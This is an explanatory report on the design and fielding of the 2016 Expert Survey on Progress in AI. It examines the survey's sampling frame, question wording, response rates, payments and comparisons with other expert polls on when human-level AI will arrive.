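# Design and fielding of the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI

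## What was the 2016 survey and why was it run?

The 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI was an online questionnaire that asked machine learning researchers when artificial intelligence would reach various levels of ability, and what the consequences would be. Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, ran it with the academics Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published papers at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, NIPS and ICML, and 352 replied. AI Impacts has repeated the survey three times since, and the series is now called ESPAI.

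Grace also had a post at the Future of Humanity Institute, a centre at Oxford University where Evans and Dafoe worked. Dafoe was also in Yale's political science department, as was Zhang. The institute supported the work along with the Future of Life Institute and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy was looking into the risks of advanced AI at the time, so a sceptic might wonder whether the funders got the answers they wanted. Grace responded to this worry about the series as a whole in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in 2025. She said that money for such surveys has been easy to find, and that much of it goes to paying respondents, which the team does to reduce bias. Since Grace is an interested party, a better safeguard is that AI Impacts published the full list of questions, which anyone can check for slant.

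Responses came in between 3 May and 28 June 2016, starting less than two months after AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. AI Impacts' web page on the results, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), has a suggested citation dated 14 December 2016, although its header gives June. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) presented the main findings in May 2017, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published a version the next year as *Viewpoint* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018). The web page and the paper sometimes give different numbers. The page mostly uses plain medians, while the paper fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. The page also covers questions that the paper leaves out, but Grace compiled it alone and the other authors did not vet much of its analysis.

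### What earlier surveys had left open

The closest predecessor was a poll that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. Grace and her co-authors thank Bostrom for inspiring their work, and they borrowed the central concept of his survey. There is no register of AI experts, so Müller and Bostrom approached four groups, as they report in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

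| Group | Members | How the invitation reached them | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | Participants in a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI | Personal e-mail in November 2012, over a year after the event | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 |
| AGI | Participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence, December 2012 | Announcement at the meeting, then personal e-mail about ten days later | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 |
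| EETN | Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | The association's mailing list, April 2013 | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2050 |
| TOP100 | The 100 most-cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft Academic Search | Personal e-mail, May 2013, to addresses found on the web | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 |
| All | | | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 |

Müller and Bostrom kept the form short because they wanted a high response rate. It had four questions on AI and three on the respondent. Each personal e-mail contained a unique link, and two reminders followed at ten-day intervals. The Greek members got their reminders through the mailing list because the organisers could not obtain individual addresses. Anyone who belonged to two groups received one request, and their reply counted in both.

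A survey's results can at best represent the people on its sampling frame, the list from which it draws its invitations. Müller and Bostrom used four frames and also reported a pooled result, whose make-up depended on how willing each group was to reply. The AGI conference attendees were a fifth of the people invited but supplied 42% of the replies. Müller and Bostrom described them as committed to the view that the field should return to pursuing general intelligence. The pooled median was 2040, the same as the AGI group's, while both groups of mostly technical researchers had a median of 2050. About two thirds of the replies came from participants in conferences that Müller and Bostrom had run or hosted.

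Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who reply to a survey differ, on the matter asked about, from those who do not. A low response rate leaves room for this error but does not prove it. If the people who don't reply hold similar views to those who do, a 10% response rate only makes the survey less precise. In this case there was a specific reason to worry, because people who found the whole idea of human-level AI confused might ignore the invitation. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI who had given a keynote in Thessaloniki, told the organisers, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire."

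To find out what non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom drew a random sample of 28 of them, 17 from the most-cited authors and 11 from the Thessaloniki conference, and pressed them by personal e-mail to reply. Three did. The two from the most-cited group expected human-level AI earlier than both the mean and the median of their group. The one conference participant expected it earlier than the group's mean but later than its median. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the idea that non-respondents expect later dates, though they granted that the sample was far too small for a confident judgment. The evidence is weaker still because 25 of the 28 did not reply even when pressed, and anyone who shared Dreyfus's view of the exercise was probably among them.

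Other polls were even smaller. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel (2011), for example, collected paper questionnaires from 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, and the response rate is unknown.

Luke Muehlhauser reviewed this record for Open Philanthropy in October 2015, about seven months before the 2016 survey opened. Muehlhauser (2015) wrote in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* that most existing surveys had at least one of three faults: the participants were mostly not AI scientists, they were mostly enthusiasts for human-level AI, or they were not chosen by an objective criterion. Only the poll of the 100 most-cited authors had none of these faults, and it had just 29 respondents. Muehlhauser proposed repeating roughly that poll every three to five years, with more effort to raise the response rate and perhaps a longer list of 300 names. Open Philanthropy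 later supported the 2016 survey, which matches much of this proposal, though it is unclear whether the proposal influenced it.

The 2016 team replaced the four groups with one sampling frame, everyone who had published at either of the two conferences in 2015. This choice has drawbacks, but an outsider can reconstruct the list, and nobody gets onto it by knowing the organisers or being interested in the question. That mattered because, besides estimating when human-level AI would arrive, the survey was meant to find out how common concern about AI risk was among researchers. By 2016 many people had the impression that such concern had become mainstream in the field. AI Impacts pointed out that public statements alone cannot show whether it is limited to a vocal minority or shared much more widely. Finding out requires asking researchers who have not volunteered an opinion.

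### What the questionnaire asked

Grace and her co-authors developed the questions through interviews with machine learning researchers. The topics came in roughly this order:

1. When AI will match or surpass people at everything. The questionnaire approached this in three ways: directly, through a series of questions about particular occupations, and through questions about how far the respondent's own research area had come, from which the team could extrapolate.
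2. Whether an "intelligence explosion" will follow, in which AI that does most research speeds up its own improvement.
3. How good or bad the long-run effect on humanity will be.
4. How much slower progress would have been over the past decade with, for instance, half the researchers or half the funding.
5. Why people disagree about dates, and whether fears about AI come from misunderstandings of the research.
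6. When each of 32 narrow tasks, called milestones, will become feasible. Folding laundry is one, and writing a New York Times best-seller is another.
7. Whether an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that a capable system with slightly wrong goals could do great harm, points to an important problem, and how much priority society should give to research on AI safety.
8. The respondent's background, including how much thought he or she had given to these subjects before.

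The full survey was far too long for one sitting, so each respondent saw only part of it. The software assigned questions at random, so people who received one version of a question should resemble those who received another, apart from chance differences. This also let the team test for framing effects, which are differences in answers caused by how a question is worded rather than what it asks. For example, a question can ask in how many years an event will have a 50% chance of having happened, or how likely it is to have happened within 20 years. A respondent with settled beliefs would describe the same expectations either way, so if the groups' expectations differ by more than chance would explain, the wording is responsible.

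The survey's central term was high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." Respondents were told to disregard any part of a task in which being human is itself an advantage, such as being acceptable as a jury member. They were also told to "think feasibility, not adoption", meaning they should estimate when machines could do the work, whether or not anyone used them for it.

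Müller and Bostrom had coined the term "HLMI" to avoid phrases like "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", which might have tied their questionnaire to a particular camp. They defined it as a machine that could do "most human professions" at least as well as an ordinary person, though they later thought they should have defined "most". The 2016 definition is much more demanding, since it requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. By contrast, a definition Muehlhauser had suggested allowed a machine to cost up to 10,000 times as much as the worker it matched.

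The stricter wording was deliberate, because Grace suspected that people had taken the earlier definition to mean a fairly low level of performance. But the change makes it difficult to compare results over time. Earlier surveys had put the median date for a 50% chance of something like HLMI between 2035 and 2050, and the most similar question in 2016 gave 2057. Grace and colleagues note that a less demanding definition should, other things being equal, produce earlier dates. So the later date may mean that researchers had become more cautious, or only that the definition was stricter. Giving a random share of respondents the old definition would have helped to separate the two explanations, but the 2016 questionnaire did not do this.

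### The answers, and the rounds that followed

In the aggregate forecast, HLMI had a 10% chance of arriving within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45. The team produced this forecast by averaging the probability curves they fitted to each respondent's answers. Full automation of labor, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, had a 50% chance of arriving within about 120 years. The much later date is odd, since machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. Respondents expected 20 of the 32 milestones within a decade. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of HLMI would be extremely bad (the questionnaire's example was human extinction) and a 20% chance that it would be extremely good. Nearly half wanted society to give more priority to safety research. By Grace's account, the paper was the 16th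 "most discussed" in the world in 2017.

The survey could record AI researchers' opinions well even if those researchers were poor forecasters. Müller and Bostrom had said that they wanted to gauge perceptions, not obtain well-founded predictions. Grace and her co-authors were somewhat more hopeful. They conceded that a long study of political experts had found them worse at prediction than crude statistical extrapolation, and that progress which depends on scientific breakthroughs might be even harder to predict. But they also pointed out that long-run progress has been regular in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy, and that an average of many forecasts tends to beat one picked at random. Neither point shows that the 45-year figure is accurate. Their third point is more useful because it offers a test. The respondents expected many milestones within the next decade, so it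 would soon be possible to check how well they could forecast, at least over short periods and for narrow tasks.

Zhang and other colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers again in 2019 and published the results in 2022 as *Forecasting AI Progress*. AI Impacts does not count that survey among its own rounds. It ran its second round in 2022, with 738 respondents, and Grace (2022) released preliminary results that August. The third round, in October 2023, had 2,778 respondents after the team extended its invitations from two publication venues to six. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all of the 2023 questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022, so the 2016 wording still shapes what the later rounds can measure.

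A fourth round took place in 2024. Grace still described its results as forthcoming at the end of October 2025, but they are now public in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts calls this round the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time, but its own 2023 round was larger by over a thousand respondents.

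## Who was invited, and whom do they represent?

For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues tried to write to everyone who had published at NIPS 2015 or ICML 2015, and should have missed only those for whom they had no working e-mail address. In 2022, AI Impacts wrote to a randomly chosen half of the authors, because it was sharing the e-mail addresses with another survey.

AI Impacts prefers this method to two common alternatives, in which the organisers judge who counts as an expert or the survey spreads from person to person. Because the list was fixed, the team knew how many people could have replied and could report a response rate, which isn't possible when a link spreads freely and nobody knows how many people saw it. The team could also look up the backgrounds of people who did not reply.

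### What an author list costs

Inviting researchers from author lists gives each co-author an equal say. If a professor and five doctoral students write a paper, all six are invited, and the students' answers can outnumber the professor's five to one. Laboratories whose papers have many co-authors therefore have more say than people who work alone.

This would distort the forecasts only if junior and senior researchers expected different things. Grace and colleagues tested for such a difference in the HLMI forecasts and found none that was statistically significant. They estimate that researchers one standard deviation above average in citations (on a logarithmic scale) expected HLMI to take about 10% less time, while those one standard deviation above average in seniority expected it to take about 10% more. The margins of error are wide. For seniority, they run from roughly 15% less time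 to 42% more, so students and professors could still differ moderately.

The list also leaves out engineers and managers in industry who do not publish, however much they know about what their companies can build, and anyone who published in 2014 or 2016 but not in 2015. Many specialists in robotics, language and computer vision publish mainly at their own conferences, so the list often left out the people best placed to say when robots would fold laundry, assemble Lego sets and outrun the fastest humans over five kilometres, all of which the questionnaire asked about.

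### The 1,634 people contacted

Neither the paper nor AI Impacts' results page gives the number of papers at the two conferences or the number of different people who wrote them, so readers can't work out from these sources what share of the authors the team reached.

The paper reports that 1,634 people were contacted. This is slightly more than the figure of about 1,600 authors that Grace (2016) gave in *Metasurvey*, a blog post of 12 May 2016, even though the earlier figure included people who were later excluded because they had no usable address. Perhaps Grace was rounding and 1,634 was the length of the whole list, or perhaps the list grew after May. The published record does not reconcile the two figures.

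The difference is small, but it affects what the response rate means. If 1,634 was the whole list, some of those people never received an invitation, and the response rate among those who did was higher than the published 21%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which describes the 2023 round, gives an idea of how much higher. It reports that about 21,800 names were collected and addresses were found for 20,066 of them, but messages to 1,607 of these addresses (8%) bounced or failed. If 8% of the 2016 addresses had also failed, about 1,500 people would have received the invitation and the response rate would have been 23%.

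### Who replied

The respondents came from 43 countries, and about 92% were men. Grace and colleagues found 52 countries among everyone whose background they looked up, including a sample of people who had not replied. Of the respondents, 82% worked in academia and 21% in industry. These figures add up to more than 100%, presumably because some people worked in both.

Most respondents were fairly early in their careers. The paper gives a median career length of six years, probably based on a question that asked some respondents how long they had worked in their main area of AI research. The team also searched public profiles and found that respondents had started their doctorates an average of 8.6 years earlier and had an average of 2,740 citations each. A few very famous people raise the citation average. Averaging on a logarithmic scale, which greatly reduces their effect, gives about 365.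 The search data cover 406 respondents, but the paper counts only 352 and does not explain the difference.

About 31% of respondents had been undergraduates in Asia, 27% in Europe and 25% in North America. This mix matters more to the headline forecast than seniority does. In aggregate, respondents who had studied in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America gave it a 50% chance within 74 years. The overall figure of 45 years therefore depends partly on who published at these two conferences in 2015. A list with fewer people who had studied in Asia would probably have produced a later date.

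### Were they AI researchers?

In the May 2016 blog post, Grace invited readers to guess the survey's results and gave them some facts about the respondents, including that "a decent fraction are not AI researchers", since the list consisted of everyone who had published at the two conferences. She suggested that readers might also like to predict what the real AI researchers would say.

According to AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, the last page of the questionnaire asked "Are you an AI researcher?", to be answered yes or no, and had a box for the person's main research areas. But neither the paper nor the longer results page reports how many people said yes, or whether their forecasts differed from those of people who said no. Much other material also went unreported. In *Some survey results!*, Grace (2017) described a spreadsheet of 344 columns, more than half of them for written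 answers, and warned that it might take a while to release everything.

The only published information about respondents' fields is a remark in the paper that the highly cited respondents were mostly in machine learning, but also in statistics, theoretical computer science and neuroscience. A statistician who studies how quickly an estimate converges is an expert in that subject, but not obviously in when a machine could replace a surgeon. Even a count of respondents who said they worked on AI would have been hard to interpret, since some people working on machine learning in 2016 may not have described their work as AI.

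The paper's subtitle refers to evidence from "AI experts", but the sampling frame was NIPS and ICML authors. Grace and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that this group represents machine learning but not AI as a whole. Grace (2017), in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, guessed more modestly that the data were "a reasonable slice" of machine learning researchers who publish in good venues, which fits the frame well. These researchers may also be a good group to ask, because machine learning was behind much of the recent progress in AI. But whether their answers represent AI researchers in general depends on whether other AI researchers hold similar views.

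### Do other AI researchers expect something different?

The closest check is a survey that Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at UNSW Sydney, ran in January and February 2017. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) reports replies from 200 authors at two general AI conferences, AAAI 2015 and IJCAI 2011, and from 101 robotics experts, drawn from fellows of a professional society and authors at a leading conference. For comparison, Walsh also put the questions to readers of a news article on the website The Conversation.

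All three groups gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. Half of the NIPS and ICML authors who received the direct HLMI question answered in the same form, so their medians can be compared with Walsh's.

| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS and ICML authors, 2016 | About half of 259 | About 2031 | 2057 | About 2116 |
| General AI authors, 2017 | 200 | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
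| Roboticists, 2017 | 101 | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Readers of The Conversation, 2017 | 548 | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The three groups of researchers gave similar forecasts at every level of probability, and the general readers' forecasts were far from all of them. Grace and colleagues concluded that their findings on HLMI hold up when the experts come from outside machine learning. They added that the gap between their result and Walsh's is tiny compared with the gap between people who had studied in Asia and those who had studied in North America.

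Walsh's results match the 2016 survey's less closely than they appear to. Grace and colleagues call Walsh's question "almost identical" to theirs, but Walsh used Müller and Bostrom's less demanding definition of HLMI. His experts should therefore have given earlier dates, but they gave slightly later ones. If both surveys had used the same definition, general AI researchers and roboticists might have been more cautious than machine learning researchers.

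The order of the questions may have had the opposite effect. Walsh's respondents answered the HLMI question after judging whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation within two decades. In the 2016 survey, people who first considered particular occupations and then estimated when all occupations would be automated gave a median of 90 years, while those asked directly about HLMI gave 40. If thinking about jobs makes people more cautious, Walsh's format pushed the dates later, which could have hidden the effect of the easier definition.

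Finally, Walsh estimated the medians, including 2061, by interpolating between the years respondents could choose, which went from 2050 to 2075 to 2100. With choices 25 years apart, a match to within four years is partly luck. Walsh also gives no response rate for either group of experts, and sent questionnaires to roboticists until at least 100 had replied. The survey still makes it unlikely that machine learning authors were decades out of line with the rest of the field, but it is too imprecise to support a finer comparison.

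Another poll surveyed the field's most senior people. In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, had a single question sent to 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Fellowship usually recognises at least ten years of significant contributions. Walsh reports that 80 replied, including Geoffrey Hinton and Peter Norvig. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when we would achieve it.

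None of the fellows chose the next 10 years. Six chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years, and 20 chose never. This is compatible with the 2016 survey, since someone who expected HLMI in 40 years would have chosen "more than 25 years", but so would someone who expected it in 300. Superintelligence is also a higher bar than HLMI, and the fellows could not express uncertainty. The most interesting result is probably that a quarter said never, because the 2016 question about years until HLMI did not offer that option. Etzioni's poll is too coarse to show whether eminent AI researchers disagreed with the NIPS and ICML authors.

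The 2023 round allowed a more direct comparison, because everyone answered the same questionnaire. AI Impacts kept the two original conferences (NIPS had by then become NeurIPS) and added ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. About 58% of the people who opened the survey had published at NeurIPS or ICML. Grace and colleagues compared authors from the original conferences with authors from the added venues on the date at which they gave each milestone a 50% chance of being feasible. The two groups differed by about three months for HLMI and by about six years for full automation of labor, a forecast more than ninety years away. On 35 of the 38 items compared, they differed by well under a year.

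Those differences are almost suspiciously small. The same paper's comparison of the 2022 and 2023 answers on proving theorems has a margin of error of about seven years in either direction, yet the two groups of authors in 2023 differ on that task by less than a month. Two random halves of one sample would often differ by more. The paper gives no margins of error for the comparison between the two groups, so it is safer to rely on the general pattern of agreement than on the exact figures.

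The comparison is also evidence about 2023, when machine learning methods had already spread through most of AI. More than 500 of the people compared had published both at one of the original conferences and at an added venue. People who published at AAAI in 2015 probably had less in common with those who published at NIPS that year, and Walsh's survey is still the better evidence about the AAAI group.

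Nearly all of this concerns dates. Grace and colleagues noted in 2017 that groups of experts might still differ on other questions, such as how dangerous advanced AI would be. The later rounds are mildly reassuring, because AI Impacts got similar answers on the risk of human extinction after it expanded the survey from two venues to six.

### Representative does not mean accurate

Even a perfectly representative survey would show only what the field believed in 2016, and the field could still be wrong.

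How much this matters depends on how someone uses the results. Grace points out that people have often assumed nobody who works in AI worries about it causing a catastrophe. A representative survey can refute that assumption even if every date it forecasts is wrong, because the assumption is about what researchers think. But a government that wants to know when truck drivers will lose their jobs needs the forecasts to be good. Grace sees little reason to think they are highly reliable, and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

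In their account of the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues give several reasons to doubt the forecasts. Respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. They disagree so widely that most of them can't be close to the truth, and their answers change a lot when questions are reworded in ways that should not matter. Averaging many guesses helps only if some are too high and others too low.

One milestone in the 2016 survey was for AI to "routinely and autonomously prove mathematical theorems that are publishable in top mathematics journals today", and to generate the theorems as well. 31 people considered it, and their aggregate forecast was a 50% chance within about 43 years, or around 2059. The median respondent gave a 5% or 10% chance within ten years, by 2026, depending on the form of the question.

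A broader sampling frame would probably not have changed the forecast for publishable theorems much, since researchers from the added venues gave almost the same date in 2023. Respondents as a whole still expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce such theorems. But they could all be wrong, and only AI's later performance in mathematics can test the date.

The wording makes that test demanding. "Routinely" requires a steady supply of theorems, so a single celebrated proof would not be enough, and "autonomously" excludes work that a mathematician steers. Success in competitions does not count either, because the organisers choose the problems and already know the solutions. This rules out an example that Grace and colleagues mention, the silver medal that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof won at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. But under the questionnaire's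 definition, a task was feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could accomplish it within a year if it chose to. AI could therefore reach the milestone well before most mathematicians had access to such a system.

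## How were researchers contacted and paid?

Grace and colleagues invited the researchers on the list by e-mail. They worried that people with strong views on the subject would be more willing than others to take part, so they kept the survey short and confidential and left its content and goals out of the invitation. Their paper describes the invitation but does not reproduce it.

Hiding the survey's topic makes it harder for people to decide whether to reply based on their opinions about it, so those who ignore the survey will mostly be people who are busy or dislike questionnaires. They may still differ from the people who reply, but the difference probably has less to do with what they expect from AI.

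Müller and Bostrom had been much more open. They wrote to researchers that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence*, and asked them to respond "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". But this also meant that sceptics knew what they would be contributing to, and Dreyfus, for one, declined.

### What the senders' names gave away

The 2016 paper does not list the names and affiliations that recipients saw in the invitation e-mail, but the later invitations included some of both, and Grace accepts in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that some people recognise the team. A recipient in 2016 who looked Grace up could have found a technical report on progress in algorithms that she had written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. From 12 May, they could also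 have found a blog post in which Grace listed the survey's topics, including intelligence explosions and safety research.

Probably few people went to this trouble. Grace thinks MIRI was much less famous in 2016 than it later became, and that hardly anyone had heard of AI Impacts. Even in 2024, only four respondents mentioned Grace by name in their written answers, and two of those said they were familiar with her. Others may have recognised her name without mentioning it.

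Grace also points out that the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although the team had become better known by the later surveys. If recognition were drawing in worried researchers, one might expect the median to have risen. That is some evidence against a large effect, but researchers in general could have become less worried over those years, which would have hidden it. People also like round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% while the answers on either side of it shift.

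Unlike its successors, the 2016 survey had no earlier round that could bias the researchers it invited. By 2023, many researchers had already taken the survey or read about it. Grace and colleagues report that the invitations that year described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and linked to the previous surveys.

### From the consent page to the last page

Recipients learned the general subject only when they followed the link, which led to a page headed "2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI". In AI Impacts' printout of the questionnaire, this page includes an estimated median completion time of 12 minutes and a promise to keep responses confidential. It also has a warning that many of the questions involve substantial uncertainty and a request for "current best guesses". Respondents could stop at any time, and the page gave a telephone number and e-mail address for Yale's Human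 Subjects Committee, which they could contact with questions about their rights. The page did not mention risks from AI or money.

Responses were confidential but not anonymous. To test whether senior or highly cited researchers expected HLMI sooner, the team had to know who had given which answers. Müller and Bostrom, by contrast, had promised their respondents anonymity. Anyone worried about a colleague learning of an embarrassing forecast would have had to trust the 2016 team to keep it private, though few of the questions seem sensitive enough for this to have changed many answers.

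The 12-minute figure was an advance estimate. The software timed respondents on each page, so the team could have checked the estimate, but the paper repeats it without reporting the recorded times. The estimate for the 2023 questionnaire was 16 minutes.

Respondents then worked through seven numbered stages, and human extinction first came up in the third. People could still leave when they saw what the survey was about. In the 2023 survey, 492 of the 3,270 people who opened the questionnaire answered nothing, though they could see at most three pages before having to answer a question. The 2016 paper has no equivalent count.

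The last page thanked respondents, promised to send them results, and finally named the people running the survey. It listed Grace and Salvatier as affiliated with MIRI, Dafoe with Yale, and Zhang with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It did not mention Evans or AI Impacts. Respondents could choose to be acknowledged in print and could ask for an invitation to a forthcoming Oxford survey on automation and jobs.

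Mentioning MIRI only at the end was useful because some people might have declined to take part if they had seen its name first, and others might have adjusted their answers to please or annoy the organisation. The consent page named only Yale, so a respondent who knew nothing more would have taken the survey for an ordinary university study. But if the invitation e-mail had already given Grace's affiliation as MIRI, the order of the later pages made little difference.

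### One chance in ten of $250

The paper says only that participants "were offered a financial reward for completing the survey". The survey's closing page says the team was sending every tenth person $250, an average of $25 per respondent. For 352 respondents, that comes to 35 payments, or about $8,800. If the team counted the 406 people in its demographic data, the total would be about $10,000.

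Whether this money persuaded anyone to take part depends on what they knew about it when deciding. The paper's wording implies that the offer came before the survey, presumably in the invitation, but doesn't specify whether recipients learned the amount or the odds. "A financial reward" might suggest a sure payment, "a one in ten chance of $250" is a good lottery, and "a chance to win a prize" sounds like many offers that people ignore. The closing page can't show what recipients knew beforehand, because respondents saw it only after they had finished.

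Survey researchers generally find that a small sum sent with the invitation raises response more than a sum promised for completion, and that lotteries tend to do least. The 2016 team chose a weak form of payment, since the money came afterwards and only to some people. But it may have had little choice, because paying in advance is awkward by e-mail, especially when recipients are spread over dozens of countries. Grace has described having to send $50 to 2,000 people through many different banking systems as miserable. A lottery reduced the transfers from about 350 to about 35, and $250 may attract a well-paid professional who would not bother to claim $25.

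The most relevant experiment was part of the 2023 round and used a guaranteed payment. AI Impacts put 20,066 email addresses in random order, then offered $50 to the first 1,003 people and nothing to the next 1,003. After four days the response rate was substantially higher in the paid group, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. People could take the money as a gift card or a prepaid card, or give it to charity, although in some countries they could only donate it.

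Because the pilot assigned AI authors to groups at random, it is good evidence that paying them increases responses. The published accounts of the pilot do not give the two response rates, so the size of the effect is unknown. The pilot also lasted only four days. Some people in the paid group may have just replied sooner than they would have otherwise, in which case the gap would have narrowed after a few reminders. The pilot compared $50 with nothing, so it can't show how well a one in ten chance of $250 would have worked.

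Offering more money does not necessarily raise the response rate. In the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about the 2023 round, a critic put the cost of paying respondents at $138,000. The critic suggested inviting about 4,000 people and offering them $100 each instead, which might raise the response rate for less money. Someone who was evidently an organiser replied that the team had tried $100 the previous year and that "if anything it lowered the response rate". The critic doubted this and asked whether the result was statistically significant. The $100 trial does not seem to have settled the question, since the organiser's comment included no numbers and in 2025 Grace still listed paying some respondents much more than $50 as something the team could do to estimate bias.

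Paying respondents is also meant to reduce bias, and a higher response rate is useful only as a means to that. Another commenter in the same discussion argued that if people take part for the money, their opinions about AI matter less to the decision, but academics and junior researchers may then be more likely to reply. This seems right, and the tradeoff was probably a good one for the 2016 survey. The regression on citations and seniority found no detectable relation between either one and forecasts of HLMI, whereas a sample selected by its opinions about AI would have damaged the main results. It is much less clear that an average of $25, paid by lottery, was enough to have either effect.

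### Eight weeks in the field

The team was still working on the questionnaire a few weeks before the first replies. On 30 March, Grace (2016), in *Concrete AI tasks bleg*, announced the survey to readers of the AI Impacts blog and asked for tasks that AI could not yet do but might manage before it surpassed humans at everything. She hoped to describe the methods publicly before the survey began so that people could criticise them, but the team eventually decided to start soon instead. It had already received plenty of private feedback, some of it from blog readers, but critics lost the chance to object in public while the design could still change.

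The first completed survey dates from 3 May. By 12 May the team had some responses and, in Grace's words, "about a thousand people to ask". The list had about 1,600 names, so the team had invited at most about 600 people by then and sent most of the invitations later. The published questionnaire file is titled "16-05-17 AI Survey 12 – final", which presumably means 17 May 2016, two weeks after the first reply.

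Some early respondents therefore probably answered an earlier version. AI Impacts acknowledges one difference, which is that a few people in an initial round may have received slightly different wording for the question about whether technological progress would speed up dramatically after HLMI. The results page leaves out those answers, so this change can hardly have affected the medians there.

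Any other changes would matter more, because nobody has published a list of them. If the 600 people invited first replied at the same rate as everyone else, they supplied about 130 of the 352 responses. A small edit partway through would probably make little difference to a question that most people received, but it could matter more for the milestones, which each went to fewer people. Only 24 people considered the StarCraft milestone, and about nine of them would have come from the early group. There is no sign that the team reworded any milestones, and AI Impacts' reference to a "small number" of respondents suggests that the initial round was well short of 600 people. The final version mistakenly asked about the chance of HLMI within 40 years instead of the intended 50.

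It is also unclear how the team chose the people it contacted first. If it picked them at random, early and late respondents should hold similar views, and a change of wording would only add noise. If it started with, for example, researchers who had published at one of the conferences, a difference between early and late answers could come from differences between the two groups or from changes to the questionnaire. In 2023 the team avoided this problem by shuffling the addresses before drawing the pilot groups.

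The staggered start still left everyone enough time to respond. Even researchers invited at the end of May had four weeks before the last response came in on 28 June, while most people in the 2023 survey had nine days.

### The public guessing game

In the blog post of 12 May, Grace also invited readers to guess the median answer to each question, using a second copy of the survey that she called a metasurvey. She thought that people who wrote down a guess would know whether to be surprised by the results, and that the team might learn whether surveys like this one change people's beliefs. Each visitor received a random selection of questions, as the real respondents did, but the post also linked to a printout of the whole questionnaire.

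The guesses went into a separate copy, so they could not get mixed up with the data. But someone on the sampling frame might read the post before receiving the invitation. They would then know the topic, and might also have spent time predicting their colleagues' answers, which is different from giving their own. The timing was poor because the team had yet to contact about a thousand people. Readers of a blog about the future of AI are also the sort of people a vague invitation is meant not to favour.

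The effect was still probably small. Only 8% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the timing of HLMI, and that group presumably included most regular readers of the blog. If ten of the 352 respondents came because of the post and all ten gave unusually early dates, removing them would move the median only to the answer that had been at about the 51st percentile. Even so, the team could have avoided the risk with no downside by waiting until July to post the game.

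### Reminders and logos

By 2023 the team had a much more elaborate routine, announcing the survey some days before inviting people and sending most of them four reminders within nine days.

| | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Topic given in the invitation | None | "The future of AI progress" |
| Advance notice | Not reported | Yes |
| Payment | $250 to every tenth person | $50 to each person, or an equivalent reward |
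| Average value per respondent | $25 | $50 |
| Reminders | Not reported | Four for most people, five for the pilot groups |
| Time between invitation and close | Up to eight weeks | Nine days for most people |
| Estimated median length | 12 minutes | 16 minutes |

For the 2022 survey, AI Impacts collected addresses from conference papers, other public data and the records of earlier surveys. The first messages brought response rates of 8% to 9%, and several reminders roughly doubled that to about 17%. The 2016 team may well have sent reminders too, since a 21% response rate would be remarkable for a single e-mail, but their paper does not mention any.

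Grace also used the 2022 round to test different logos and affiliations. Some invitations had the name or logo of Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI or AI Impacts, some had a combination of these, and some had none. All the logo combinations produced similar response rates. Response rates varied more between affiliations, but not in a way that made sense. Oxford on its own did especially well, while Oxford together with its own Future of Humanity Institute did especially badly. Grace attributed this to noise.

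She acknowledges that this was not a careful experiment. She wanted more replies, so she sent out tiny batches one after another, changed other parts of the message at the same time, and concentrated on whatever seemed promising. She gives no batch sizes, but even with 200 people per version, a gap of five percentage points between two versions could easily be chance. She thinks she would have noticed if the MIRI or AI Impacts logo had made people notably more willing to take part.

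Even a perfect version of this test would not have shown whether the logo changed which researchers responded. A MIRI logo might attract researchers who worry about AI and put off an equal number who find such worries silly, which could change the answers without changing the response rate. To detect this, the team would have to compare the forecasts of people who saw different logos, and Grace reports only response rates.

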